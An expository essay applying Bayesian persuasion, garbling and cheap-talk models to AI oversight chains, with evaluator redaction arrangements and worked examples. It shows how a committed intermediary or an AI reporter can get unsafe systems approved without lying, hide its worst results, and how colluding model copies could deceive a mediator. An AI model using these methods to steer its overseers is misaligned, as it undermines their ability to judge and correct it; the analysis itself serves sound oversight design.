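# Information design by intermediaries who filter reports to overseers of AI systems

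## The reporting chain and a first worked example

Information design is the branch of game theory that studies how one party can influence another's decision by controlling what the other learns. The informed party chooses only what to disclose and in how much detail, and does not change the decision-maker's options or payoffs. The simplest version has two parties, one who knows something and one who acts on it.

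Oversight of AI systems usually involves at least one intermediary. A safety committee, a regulator or a customer has to decide whether a system is fit to deploy, but few of them read raw logs or complete test results. They read what passes through a summariser, an automated monitor or an evaluator's published report, and whoever runs that filter may have their own interests.

The parties form a chain in which the reporter observes the facts, the intermediary receives the report and decides what to pass on, and the overseer acts on what arrives. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, model this chain mathematically with any number of intermediaries. One of their examples is a company whose board informs the chief executive, who informs a team leader, who informs the engineers. Another is political news that passes through a newspaper and then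 a censor. Each party has its own payoff, which depends on the overseer's action and on the facts. An intermediary can hold back or blur what it received, but it cannot add information.

A learned system, meaning a program that gets its behaviour from training on data, can occupy either of the first two places in the chain. An AI agent that writes an account of its own work is a reporter. A language model that reads the agent's transcript and raises a flag, or condenses a thousand pages of evaluation results into one, is an intermediary. An agent that does a task and also writes the only summary anyone reads is both, so the chain is one link shorter than in its diagram, and the same party sees the facts and filters them.

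### Two filters in use

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the chain includes an evaluator. The company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so outsiders examine the material and publish evidence and conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, so these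 never enter the chain.

Other evaluators work under tighter terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic therefore filters reports in both this chain and the previous one, but can veto publication only in this one.

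OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced work with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods" as well as publication. In September, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to address findings before assessors published them. This filter can therefore affect when a finding is published as well as what it contains.

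Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI receives the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings without redactions, so two overseers see different amounts of the same investigation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

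In these arrangements the evaluator is the reporter, the developer is the intermediary, and the public or a regulator receives the report. The developer also decides what the evaluator gets to see, so it controls information going both to and from the evaluator. Predicting what the developer will let through requires knowing what it wants, and its motives are mixed. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A developer that redacts only to protect trade secrets may therefore still remove evidence of danger.

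METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, involved a large redaction. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended it by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. This assessment began before the embedded-evaluator scheme and is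 separate from it, so its redaction terms may differ.

A reader of that document has a conclusion, a partial list of what is missing and a rough idea of why it is missing. We need a few definitions to state precisely how probable the reader should consider the conclusion, given this information.

### Beliefs and reporting rules

The state is the fact the overseer wants to know. Here it has two values, safe and unsafe. The prior is the probability the overseer assigns to each value before any report arrives, and the posterior is the probability the overseer assigns after a report. The prior probability that the system is safe is $p$.

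A reporting rule gives the probability of each signal for each thing its user might observe. If the user observes the state directly, the rule is a list of numbers $\pi(s \mid \text{safe})$ and $\pi(s \mid \text{unsafe})$, one pair for every possible signal $s$. An overseer who knows the rule and receives $s$ works out the posterior $q_s$ with Bayes' rule:

$$q_s = \frac{p\,\pi(s \mid \text{safe})}{p\,\pi(s \mid \text{safe}) + (1-p)\,\pi(s \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

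Suppose a monitor flags 90% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones, and 30% of all systems are safe. It then flags 69% of all systems (63% that are unsafe and 6% that are safe). A flagged system is safe with probability 0.06/0.69, about 0.09, and an unflagged system is safe with probability 0.24/0.31, about 0.77. An overseer who is wrong about the monitor's rule could misread these results. For example, if the monitor really caught only half of the unsafe systems, no flag would be much weaker evidence of safety.

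If one weights each posterior by how often it occurs, the average is the prior. In the example, 0.69 × 0.087 + 0.31 × 0.774 = 0.30. This holds for every reporting rule. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the total probability of the signal, $P(s)$, so $P(s)\,q_s = p\,\pi(s \mid \text{safe})$, and adding up over all signals gives

$$\sum_s P(s)\,q_s = p$$

Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility. A filter that the overseer understands cannot make the overseer more optimistic on average. If the filter raises the overseer's belief in safety in some cases, it has to lower that belief in others.

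The converse is also true, and later calculations rely mainly on it. For any collection of posteriors with frequencies that make them average to the prior, some reporting rule produces exactly those posteriors at those frequencies. The rule sends signal $s$ with probability $P(s)\,q_s/p$ when the system is safe and $P(s)(1-q_s)/(1-p)$ when it is unsafe. Someone designing a filter can therefore start by choosing which beliefs to induce and how often, and leave wording and formats for later.

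All of this assumes that the overseer knows the rule and that the party using it sticks to it. The second condition is called commitment. A party has commitment if it cannot depart from a reporting rule that it announced before anyone observed the state. Arieli and colleagues build commitment into the order of moves. The reporter announces its rule, the intermediary sees that rule and announces its own, and the overseer learns both. Only then does chance determine the state and signaling begin. A contract that fixes redaction rights before an assessment begins is a loose attempt at commitment, because someone who has seen the findings still has to decide which redactions count as narrow.

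### What garbling does to a report

An intermediary who sees only the reporter's signal can apply a second reporting rule to it. Call the probability of passing on $t$ after receiving $s$ $g(t \mid s)$. The overseer then faces the combined rule

$$\pi'(t \mid \text{state}) = \sum_s g(t \mid s)\,\pi(s \mid \text{state})$$

and $\pi'$ is a garbling of $\pi$. The state does not appear in $g$, because the intermediary knows nothing about the state beyond what $s$ revealed. Deleting a page, rounding a score to pass or fail and adding random noise are all garblings. Each posterior after a garbling is a weighted average of posteriors that the original signals would have produced, so a garbling can only pull beliefs in from the extremes. If no test result would have made the overseer more than 80% confident of safety, no honest or dishonest summary of those results can do so either, provided the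 overseer knows how the summariser works.

The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that reporting rule A is a garbling of rule B exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their prior and whatever the stakes, does at least as well with B as with A. This orders reporting rules from less to more informative, but only partially, since in many pairs neither rule is a garbling of the other.

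In a hypothetical example, 30% of AI systems are safe and an overseer can choose between two safety tests. The strict test passes half of the safe systems and none of the unsafe ones. The lenient test passes every safe system and half of the unsafe ones. The probability that a system is safe is 1 if it passes the strict test and about 0.18 if it fails. For the lenient test, the probabilities are about 0.46 and 0. An overseer who approves systems only when the probability of safety is at least 0.5 should choose the strict test, because even a pass on the lenient test falls below that threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, the overseer would approve every system under the strict test, so only the lenient test can change the decision. Which test is more informative therefore depends on how the overseer will use the result.

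Redactions fit the definition, but whether they are marked matters for the contracts above. A marked deletion garbles a report less than an unmarked one, because anyone with the marked version could close up the gaps, but nobody with the unmarked version could restore the marks. By Blackwell's result, the right to disclose redactions never hurts an overseer who understands the rule, and it may help. The mark can also be informative. METR quotes Anthropic's description of its redactions as aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers, so a reader can at least infer that Anthropic thinks it has such information.

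A delay is also a garbling, at least for decisions made during it. Until the release date, the signal is the same whatever the assessors found, so an overseer who must act before then has only its prior and whatever it can infer from the silence. The restriction on internal-only models in Transluce's agreement has the same effect on the public, and for this pilot it is permanent.

### The running example

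Suppose 30% of systems are safe. The overseer approves a system if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5, and otherwise rejects it. The intermediary gains 1 from each approval, whether or not the system is safe, and nothing from anything else. We assume the reporter passes on everything, so the intermediary sees whether each system is safe and is the only strategic party in this first calculation. The intermediary commits to a reporting rule in advance, and the overseer knows the rule.

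With no report, the overseer's belief stays at 0.3, so it rejects every system and is right 70% of the time. The intermediary gets nothing. An intermediary that recommends approval for every system does no better, because the overseer knows the recommendation is automatic and ignores it. Under full disclosure, the overseer approves the 30% of systems that are safe.

The intermediary can do better than any of these. Two signals are enough, "approve" and "reject", because if several different signals all led to approval the intermediary could merge them into one. The posterior after the merged signal would be an average of numbers that are all at least 0.5. Let $x$ be the probability of sending "approve" for a safe system and $y$ the probability of sending it for an unsafe one. The overseer follows the recommendation only if

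$$\frac{0.3x}{0.3x + 0.7y} \ge 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad y \le \tfrac{3}{7}x$$

The intermediary wants to maximize the total approval rate, $0.3x + 0.7y$. Raising either $x$ or $y$ increases this rate, and raising $x$ also loosens the limit on $y$, so the best choice is $x = 1$ and $y = 3/7$. The intermediary then sends "approve" for every safe system and for three in seven of the unsafe ones, which gives an approval rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

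No scheme can get a larger share of systems approved. Every approved system has a posterior of at least 0.5, and by Bayes plausibility the average posterior over all systems is 0.3, so the approved share can be at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

For every hundred systems, on average:

| Intermediary's rule | Safe, approved | Unsafe, approved | Total approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
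| "Approve" for every system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Intermediary's best rule | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

Approvals go from 0 to 60%, and the overseer is right exactly as often as if it had received nothing. The reason is that "approve" leaves the belief at precisely 0.5, where approving and rejecting are equally good bets, and "reject" leads to the action the overseer would have taken anyway. No signal ever gives the overseer a strict reason to change course. (If the overseer insisted on slightly more than 0.5, the intermediary would send "approve" for slightly fewer than 3/7 of the unsafe systems and get just under 60%.)

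But the kind of mistake has changed. Without a report, the overseer rejects 30 safe systems, and with one, it approves 30 unsafe ones. A threshold of 0.5 is right for an overseer who considers these two errors equally bad. An overseer who adopted 0.5 out of habit, but considers approving an unsafe system much worse, would have been better off without the report.

Setting the threshold to match the stakes removes that harm, but the intermediary still keeps the whole benefit of the information. If approving an unsafe system is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the right threshold is 0.9, and the same argument caps approvals at 0.3/0.9, or a third of systems. Out of every hundred systems, the overseer now approves 30 safe ones and about 3.3 unsafe ones. If rejecting a safe system loses one point and approving an unsafe one loses nine, the unsafe approvals lose 30 points in total, the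 same as rejecting all 30 safe systems would.

### Steering without falsehood

A fully rational overseer that knows the rule and the intermediary's motive still approves twice as many systems as are safe, even though nobody has told it anything false. Under the announced rule, "approve" means that the system is safe with probability one half, and the overseer correctly believes this. The intermediary influences the overseer by choosing which systems get the same report. It gives "approve" to the 30 safe systems and to 30 unsafe ones, and the overseer, which can only accept or refuse all 60 together, has no reason to refuse.

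The intermediary benefits from this because the overseer's action changes abruptly at 0.5. Confidence above 0.5 gains the intermediary nothing, so it adds unsafe systems to the approved pile until the overseer's confidence in that pile falls to 0.5. It also wants the rejected pile to look as bad as possible. The overseer's beliefs must average to 0.3, so if rejected systems had some chance of being safe, fewer systems could be approved. "Reject" is therefore perfectly reliable in this example. An auditor who checked only the rejections would find no errors and might conclude that the filter was excellent, even though half of the approvals were wrong.

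The intermediary could achieve the same effect without tossing coins over individual systems. It could choose a test that all safe systems and 3/7 of unsafe systems pass, then report every result truthfully and in full. From outside, this looks like an ordinary test with a high false-pass rate. The overseer could measure this rate, but could not tell from it alone whether the designer was aiming at the threshold or had just built a mediocre test.

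The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which gave the model its name. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the outcome whatever it is. With the best choice of investigation, the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent. The intermediary here plays the prosecutor's role. Its best choice in more complicated problems can be found by concavification, which involves joining points on a graph of its payoff.

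The prosecutor's commitment comes from the duty to report the outcome. Without a similar commitment, the 60% would not hold, because an intermediary that should send "reject" for an unsafe system under its own rule would gain by sending "approve" instead. An overseer who expected this would ignore the reports. They would be cheap talk, messages that carry no penalty and don't bind the sender.

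## Choosing the model that fits the chain

The 60% approval rate in the running example depends on commitment, which many reporting chains lack. The choice of model depends on whether the overseer can check the report, whether anyone has committed to a reporting rule that the overseer knows, and whether the intermediary can add information or only remove it.

With the same hundred systems, 30 of them safe, and a party that gains from every approval, the number approved depends heavily on whether the party can commit to a reporting rule or prove that a system is safe. If it commits to its best rule, the overseer approves 60 systems. If it cannot commit but can prove that a safe system is safe, it does so for all 30, and the overseer approves only those. If it can do neither, its reports are cheap talk and the overseer approves none.

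One chain may need different models for different links. A tamper-proof log of an AI agent's test results is checkable, but the agent's description of its own work is not if nobody opens the transcript. Commitment can also be partial. A redaction contract binds the developer only loosely, so the outcome probably lies between those of the models with and without commitment. The order of moves matters too. In Arieli and colleagues' model, each intermediary sees the previous party's rule before choosing its own. They contrast this with a model by Kosenko in which the reporter and the intermediary choose simultaneously. Kosenko's model always has an equilibrium in which no information gets through, even though both parties stick to their rules.

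Modellers can easily misjudge whether an intermediary adds information. A summariser that invents details at random still only garbles the reports, because its inventions are unrelated to the state. A monitor that reruns a test or consults other records does add information, so the limits on garbling no longer apply to it. An intermediary with its own information can also change what reporters are willing to reveal. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models an AI assistant that knows the overall state of a project and passes messages between two workers with private interests. The workers may report less truthfully if the assistant shares its knowledge before they report, so sharing it afterwards can preserve factual reports.

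### When nobody can check and nobody has committed

Cheap talk can still carry information if the parties' interests partly agree, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much. Let the state $\theta$ be a safety score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer chooses a level of deployment $a$ and loses $(a-\theta)^2$, so it wants the level to match the score. The reporter loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so it wants the level to be above the score by $b$, its bias.

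Exact reports cannot be credible here. If the overseer believed every number, the reporter would report $\theta+b$. If the overseer subtracted $b$, the reporter would add $2b$, and so on. Vague reports can be credible because a reporter who exaggerates has to report the next category, which may move the overseer further than the reporter wants.

Suppose the reporter reveals only which interval contains the score, and the intervals have boundaries $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$. The overseer's best action is the midpoint of the reported interval. A reporter whose score is exactly on the boundary $t_j$ must be indifferent between the two adjacent reports, since otherwise reporters just to one side of the boundary would switch. Its preferred action, $t_j + b$, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

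$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is longer than the last by $4b$. The lengths must add up to 1, so the first one is

$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

and $N$ intervals are possible only if this is positive.

With a bias of 0.12, at most two intervals are possible. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second has length 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. The overseer chooses 0.13 after a "low" report and 0.63 after a "high" one. A reporter at 0.26 wants 0.38, which is halfway between those two choices. The overseer's average loss is about 0.035, compared with 0.083 (one twelfth) without a report. Reports are more precise at the bottom of the scale. A reporter who wants more deployment is credible when admitting to a low score, but the reassuring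 "high" report covers almost three quarters of all cases.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum number of intervals as seven at a bias of 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. (The language models tested as reporters revealed far more than this.) From 0.25 upwards there is only one interval, so a single message carries no information. These are upper limits for one-shot communication. There is always another equilibrium in which the overseer ignores every message, so the reporter has no reason to send a useful one.

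The overseer can also gain by making a commitment of its own. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that the best binding rule for the overseer in this setting is to let the reporter choose any level up to $1-b$. With a bias of 0.12, the reporter gets the level it wants as long as that level is at most 0.88. The overseer's average loss falls to about 0.012, roughly a third of its loss under cheap talk, because it accepts a small known bias in exchange for nearly exact information. The rule works only if the overseer keeps its promise. When the reporter chooses 0.5, the overseer can infer that the score is 0.38 and will want to reduce the level, and if the reporter expects that reduction, the arrangement fails.

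### When the overseer can check the report

Disclosure models apply when the reporter can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that such a reporter may reveal everything even without committing to do so in advance.

Suppose the score still lies between 0 and 1, but the reporter wants the overseer to believe it is as high as possible. If nobody disclosed, the overseer would treat silence as a score of 0.5, so every reporter with a score above 0.5 would gain by disclosing it. Silence would then come only from reporters in the lower half, so the overseer would treat it as 0.25, and everyone above 0.25 would disclose. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the reporter with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from disclosure.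 Under cheap talk, the same reporter would convey nothing, because it would always claim a score of 1.

Unravelling requires that disclosure cost nothing, that the overseer know what kind of evidence to expect, and that the overseer know the evidence exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) relaxes the last condition. If the reporter has evidence only with probability $q$, the overseer can't distinguish an honest reporter without evidence from one hiding a bad result.

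Let $t$ be the average score the overseer infers from silence. A reporter with evidence discloses scores above $t$ and hides the others. Silence therefore comes from reporters with no evidence, who make up a share $1-q$ of all cases and have an average score of 0.5, and from reporters hiding a result, who make up $qt$ and have an average score of $t/2$. The weighted average of these must equal $t$, which gives

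$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

If evidence exists three times in four, $t$ is one third, so the reporter hides the worst third of its results. The overseer receives no report in half of all cases, and in half of those the reporter is hiding a bad result. Even if evidence exists 99% of the time, the reporter can hide the worst eleventh of its results, which are the ones that matter most to an overseer who is mainly worried about rare dangerous systems. Requiring the reporter to file a list of planned tests before running any of them would help because it pushes $q$ towards 1.

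The marked redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic only partly solve this problem. Readers know that the missing evidence exists, so Anthropic can't benefit from doubt about its existence. But commercial secrecy is another innocent explanation for the gap. If some evidence is too sensitive to publish regardless of what it shows, the calculation is the same, except that $q$ is now the share of evidence that the developer could safely release. An outside party who can check whether each redaction protects a secret raises $q$ without publishing the secret.

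### Adding an intermediary to cheap talk

An intermediary who only relays messages or merges them cannot improve cheap talk from a single reporter. The reporter could have merged the messages itself, so anything credible through the intermediary was already credible without it. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends this result to chains of intermediaries who all have their own interests. When everyone uses a pure strategy (nobody randomises), the chain never conveys more than direct communication could. Reordering the intermediaries doesn't change the set of possible outcomes, and making one of them more biased can only shrink it.

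Each intermediary must prefer passing on each message to replacing it with another. With a reporter bias of 0.12, an intermediary who hears "low" believes the score is 0.13 on average. If its own bias is $c$, it wants an action of $0.13 + c$. It passes the message on if this is no closer to 0.63 than to 0.13, which means $c$ can be at most 0.25. For the "high" message, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.25. The intermediary can therefore be about twice as biased as the reporter without doing any damage, because it has only two messages to choose from.

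Beyond that limit, the overseer learns nothing from the report. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2011), in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk*, give an example with a reporter bias of 0.1 and an intermediary bias of 0.8, where the report is uninformative because the intermediary would always pass on "high". Two such intermediaries who receive the same message in parallel can restore the original outcome, because the overseer can respond to disagreement between them with an action of 0, which both dislike.

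#### How noise can help

Randomisation changes these results. Roger Myerson illustrated this with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether the sender released none or the bird got lost. This doubt makes the absence of a message less damaging for the sender, and can make communication possible where a reliable channel would allow none.

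The same idea works in the Crawford–Sobel model. With a bias of 0.3, a single direct message can't carry any information. A reporter with a score of 0 wants an action of 0.3, so if "low" led to an action near 0, it would rather be thought average and get 0.5. Suppose a neutral intermediary follows the optimal rule of Goltsman and colleagues. The reporter says whether the score is below or above 2/15 (about 0.13). The intermediary always passes on "low" but changes about 13.5% of "high" reports to "low".

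The overseer now receives "low" a quarter of the time. The average score behind that message is 0.3, so the overseer chooses 0.3. A reporter with a score of 0 wants that action and has no reason to exaggerate. After "high", the overseer chooses about 0.57. A reporter on the boundary wants 0.43, halfway between the two actions, so the arrangement is stable. The overseer's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.07 even though the noise destroys some information, because without the noise the reporter would not have provided any.

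The lowest loss any neutral intermediary can achieve in this model is $b(1-b)/3$. At a bias of 0.12 this is 0.0352, and direct cheap talk already gets within 0.0001 of it, so noise is hardly worth adding there. Up to a bias of 1/8, two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the best intermediary. Between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the best intermediary, and above 1/2 even an intermediary cannot help. *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk* (Ivanov, 2014) gives a more general condition under which an intermediary helps, including in some cases where all direct cheap talk is uninformative.

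The noise can come from the channel itself. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example with a bias of 0.1 and a channel that replaces one message in 126 with a random one. Without noise, the best equilibrium has two intervals and a loss of 0.0308. With noise, the reporter can credibly use three intervals and the loss is 0.0300. The finer intervals reduce the loss by about 0.0028, but the noise adds 0.0004 because some messages are replaced and 0.0015 because the overseer cannot tell which ones. The net benefit is tiny and depends on an equilibrium in which nearly every error looks like a "low" report, so the example is weak support for adding random noise to a real monitor.

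#### When the intermediary has its own interests

A neutral intermediary must commit to these rules in advance, because if it shares the overseer's goal, it will want to pass on a "high" report accurately once it receives one. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves that for any bias of the reporter, some self-interested intermediary with the right bias serves the overseer as well as the best neutral one, without needing commitment.

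The formulas in the supplement by Ambrus and colleagues show how this works in the example with a bias of 0.3. An intermediary with a bias of −2/15 wants slightly less deployment than the overseer does. After hearing "high", it expects a score of about 0.57 and wants an action of 0.43, halfway between the two available actions, so it is willing to change some "high" reports to "low". In equilibrium it changes 13.5% of them, exactly the share the optimal neutral rule requires.

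Ambrus and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on an indifferent intermediary choosing to randomise with precisely the right probability. The other parties need only be slightly uncertain about the intermediary's bias. An intermediary on one side of a threshold then always changes the message and one on the other side never does, which looks like randomisation to the other parties. The result is still hard to apply in practice, because the overseer would have to know the reporter's bias accurately to choose an intermediary with the right bias, and the parties would have to settle on this equilibrium instead of an uninformative one.

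An intermediary usually has to be biased in the opposite direction from the reporter to help. According to Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, Ivanov also showed that an intermediary cannot help if it is unbiased or leans the same way as the reporter but less strongly. They construct an exception with four possible scores (0, 1, 2 and 3) and an intermediary that alone knows its own bias. Suppose the reporter's bias is 0.55, and the intermediary is unbiased with probability 0.8 and has a bias of 1 otherwise. When the reporter communicates directly with the overseer, it can credibly distinguish only 0 from the other scores, and the overseer's loss is 0.5. With the intermediary, it can also distinguish 1 from the top two scores, and the loss falls to about 0.27. A reporter with a score of 0 no longer claims a 1, because a biased intermediary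 might pass that claim on as one of the top two scores.

All of these gains require the overseer to have more than two options. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, define the value of an intermediary as the ratio of the best equilibrium payoff with an intermediary to the best equilibrium payoff from direct conversation of any length. With one reporter and a yes-or-no decision, an intermediary adds nothing. In each state, the reporter wants either the highest or the lowest available chance of approval. Its message can reveal only which of these it prefers, and it can reveal that without an intermediary. An overseer who only approves or rejects systems should therefore not expect noise to help.

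#### Two reporters and a trusted mediator

A second informed reporter can help even with a yes-or-no decision. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022) models two reporters who both know the state and send private messages to a trusted mediator, who then recommends an action to the overseer. Unlike the reporters, the mediator has committed to a rule for what it does.

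Truthful reporting requires only that, when one reporter wants approval in state A and the other wants rejection in state B, the mediator recommends approval at least as often in A as in B. Suppose the first reports B and the second reports A. If the true state is A, the first reporter could have caused this mismatch by lying, so it must not lead to approval more often than two honest reports of A would. If the true state is B, the second could have caused it, so it must not lead to approval less often than two honest reports of B would. Both limits can hold only if the rule meets the condition above. Any rule that meets it for every such pair of states can work, provided the overseer is also willing to follow the recommendations.

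In the running example, both reporters want every system approved, so no such pair of states exists and the restriction does not apply. The mediator can recommend rejection whenever the reports disagree, so neither reporter gains by lying alone. This lets the mediator either approve exactly the 30 safe systems or reproduce the reporters' preferred outcome of 60 approvals, and whoever writes the mediator's rule decides which.

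If neither reporter is ever indifferent, one of four simple rules is best for the overseer. Under each rule, the overseer takes the agreed action whenever all three parties would agree. In the remaining states, the overseer always approves, always rejects, or always follows one particular reporter. The reporters sometimes do worse under the two-reporter arrangement than under persuasion, although the gap can be small. In a six-state example where the two reporters share the same preferences, their best achievable payoff is 0.754, compared with 0.758 for one reporter with commitment and 0.5 for one reporter using cheap talk.

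This setup is vulnerable to collusion. If both reporters call an unsafe system safe, the mediator cannot detect it, and Arieli and colleagues leave coordinated deviations as an open problem. Two copies of the same language model would therefore be a poor choice of reporters, because they may give the same false report without communicating. A third fully informed reporter lets the mediator rely on the majority, unless two of the three lie together.

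| Features of the chain | Model | What the overseer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Uncheckable report, no commitment | Cheap talk | Coarse intervals if interests partly agree; nothing if the reporter always wants approval |
| Checkable evidence that the overseer knows exists | Disclosure with unravelling | Full information |
| Checkable evidence that may not exist | Disclosure after Dye | Good results disclosed, worst results hidden |
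| Reporter committed to a known rule | Bayesian persuasion | Accurate beliefs, but only the information that suits the reporter |
| Reporter and intermediary both committed; intermediary can only remove information | Persuasion through a garbling intermediary | No more information than the reporter sends |
| Uncommitted reporter and intermediary | Cheap talk through a chain | No more than direct talk, unless someone randomises |
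| Uncommitted reporter, neutral intermediary with a committed noisy rule | Mediated cheap talk | Some gain for graded decisions at moderate bias; none for yes-or-no decisions |
| Two fully informed reporters and a trusted mediator | Mediated cheap talk with two reporters | Up to full information, if the reporters do not collude |
| Intermediary with its own information | Models in which later parties can add information | Possibly more than the reporter sends, though the reporter may reveal less |

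## Calculating what one intermediary lets through

When a committed intermediary can only remove information, how much the overseer learns depends on what each party gains from the decision. If the state has two values, a graph is enough to work this out.

### Finding the best rule on a graph

The calculation starts from a party's indirect utility, which is its expected payoff as a function of the overseer's final belief. For the approval-seeking party in the running example, this payoff $v(q)$ is 0 when the belief $q$ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so its graph is a single step.

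Suppose first that this party sees the state and reports directly to the overseer. A rule that leads to two beliefs, $q_1$ and $q_2$, gives the party a weighted average of $v(q_1)$ and $v(q_2)$. Bayes plausibility requires the two beliefs to average to the prior, which fixes the weights. If we draw a straight line between the points on the graph of $v$ at $q_1$ and $q_2$, the party's payoff is the height of that line at the prior. The best rule for the party uses the line that is highest there.

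At a prior of 0.3, the highest line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1). Its height at 0.3 is 0.6, the approval rate from the first calculation, and the horizontal coordinates of its ends, 0 and 0.5, are the beliefs to induce. Repeating this for every prior $p$ gives the concavification of $v$, which is the lowest curve on or above $v$ that never bends upwards. It equals $2p$ up to 0.5 and 1 beyond it.

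Kamenica and Gentzkow show how the shape of the graph determines disclosure. If $v$ is convex, every line joining two of its points lies on or above it, and full disclosure is best. If $v$ is concave, every such line lies on or below it, and disclosing nothing is best. The step is neither convex nor concave, so the party discloses part of what it knows. They also prove that no other form of communication would give the party more, so 60% remains an upper limit on approvals even if commitment is weaker than the model assumes.

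### Which reports an intermediary leaves alone

In the model by Arieli and colleagues, the reporter chooses its rule knowing that the intermediary will see the rule and then pick the garbling that suits it best. They break ties by assuming that the intermediary passes on everything unless it strictly gains by removing something. Without this assumption, an intermediary that didn't care about the outcome could threaten to block every report except a complete one, and the threat would change what the reporter sends.

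Suppose the reporter's rule leads to the beliefs $q_1$ and $q_2$. By merging or mixing the two signals, the intermediary can replace them with beliefs in between, as long as the average stays the same. It has no reason to do so if

$$\alpha\, v_M(q_1) + (1-\alpha)\, v_M(q_2) \;\ge\; v_M\big(\alpha q_1 + (1-\alpha) q_2\big) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $v_M$ is the intermediary's indirect utility. Arieli and colleagues call such a pair affine dominating. On the graph of $v_M$, the line joining the two points never passes below the curve between them.

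If the curve rises above the line at some belief $r$, the intermediary gains by mixing some of each signal to produce $r$. If it never does, no garbling can pay more than the height of the line above the prior, which is what the intermediary gets by passing the report on. The prior doesn't appear in the condition, so a pair that passes the test is safe from garbling at any prior between the two beliefs. (With more than two states, the test compares as many beliefs as there are states, and a flat surface replaces the line.)

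Their Theorem 3.2 states that the reporter's highest equilibrium payoff at prior $p$ is

$$\max\;\alpha\, v_S(q_1) + (1-\alpha)\, v_S(q_2) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha q_1 + (1-\alpha) q_2 = p,$$

where $v_S$ is the reporter's indirect utility and the maximum covers only affine dominating pairs. This is ordinary concavification with some of the lines ruled out. It follows that a single intermediary can never make the reporter better off, although adding a second one sometimes can. The reporter also needs no more signals than there are states.

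The theorem is limited to reports that the intermediary passes on unchanged, but the reporter loses nothing from this restriction. Suppose the intermediary garbles the report in some equilibrium. The reporter could send the garbled version directly. The intermediary would not gain by garbling it further, because a garbling of a garbling is also a garbling, so it could have produced the same result from the original report and would have done so if that were better for it. It therefore passes the new report on, and the overseer ends up with the same beliefs as before.

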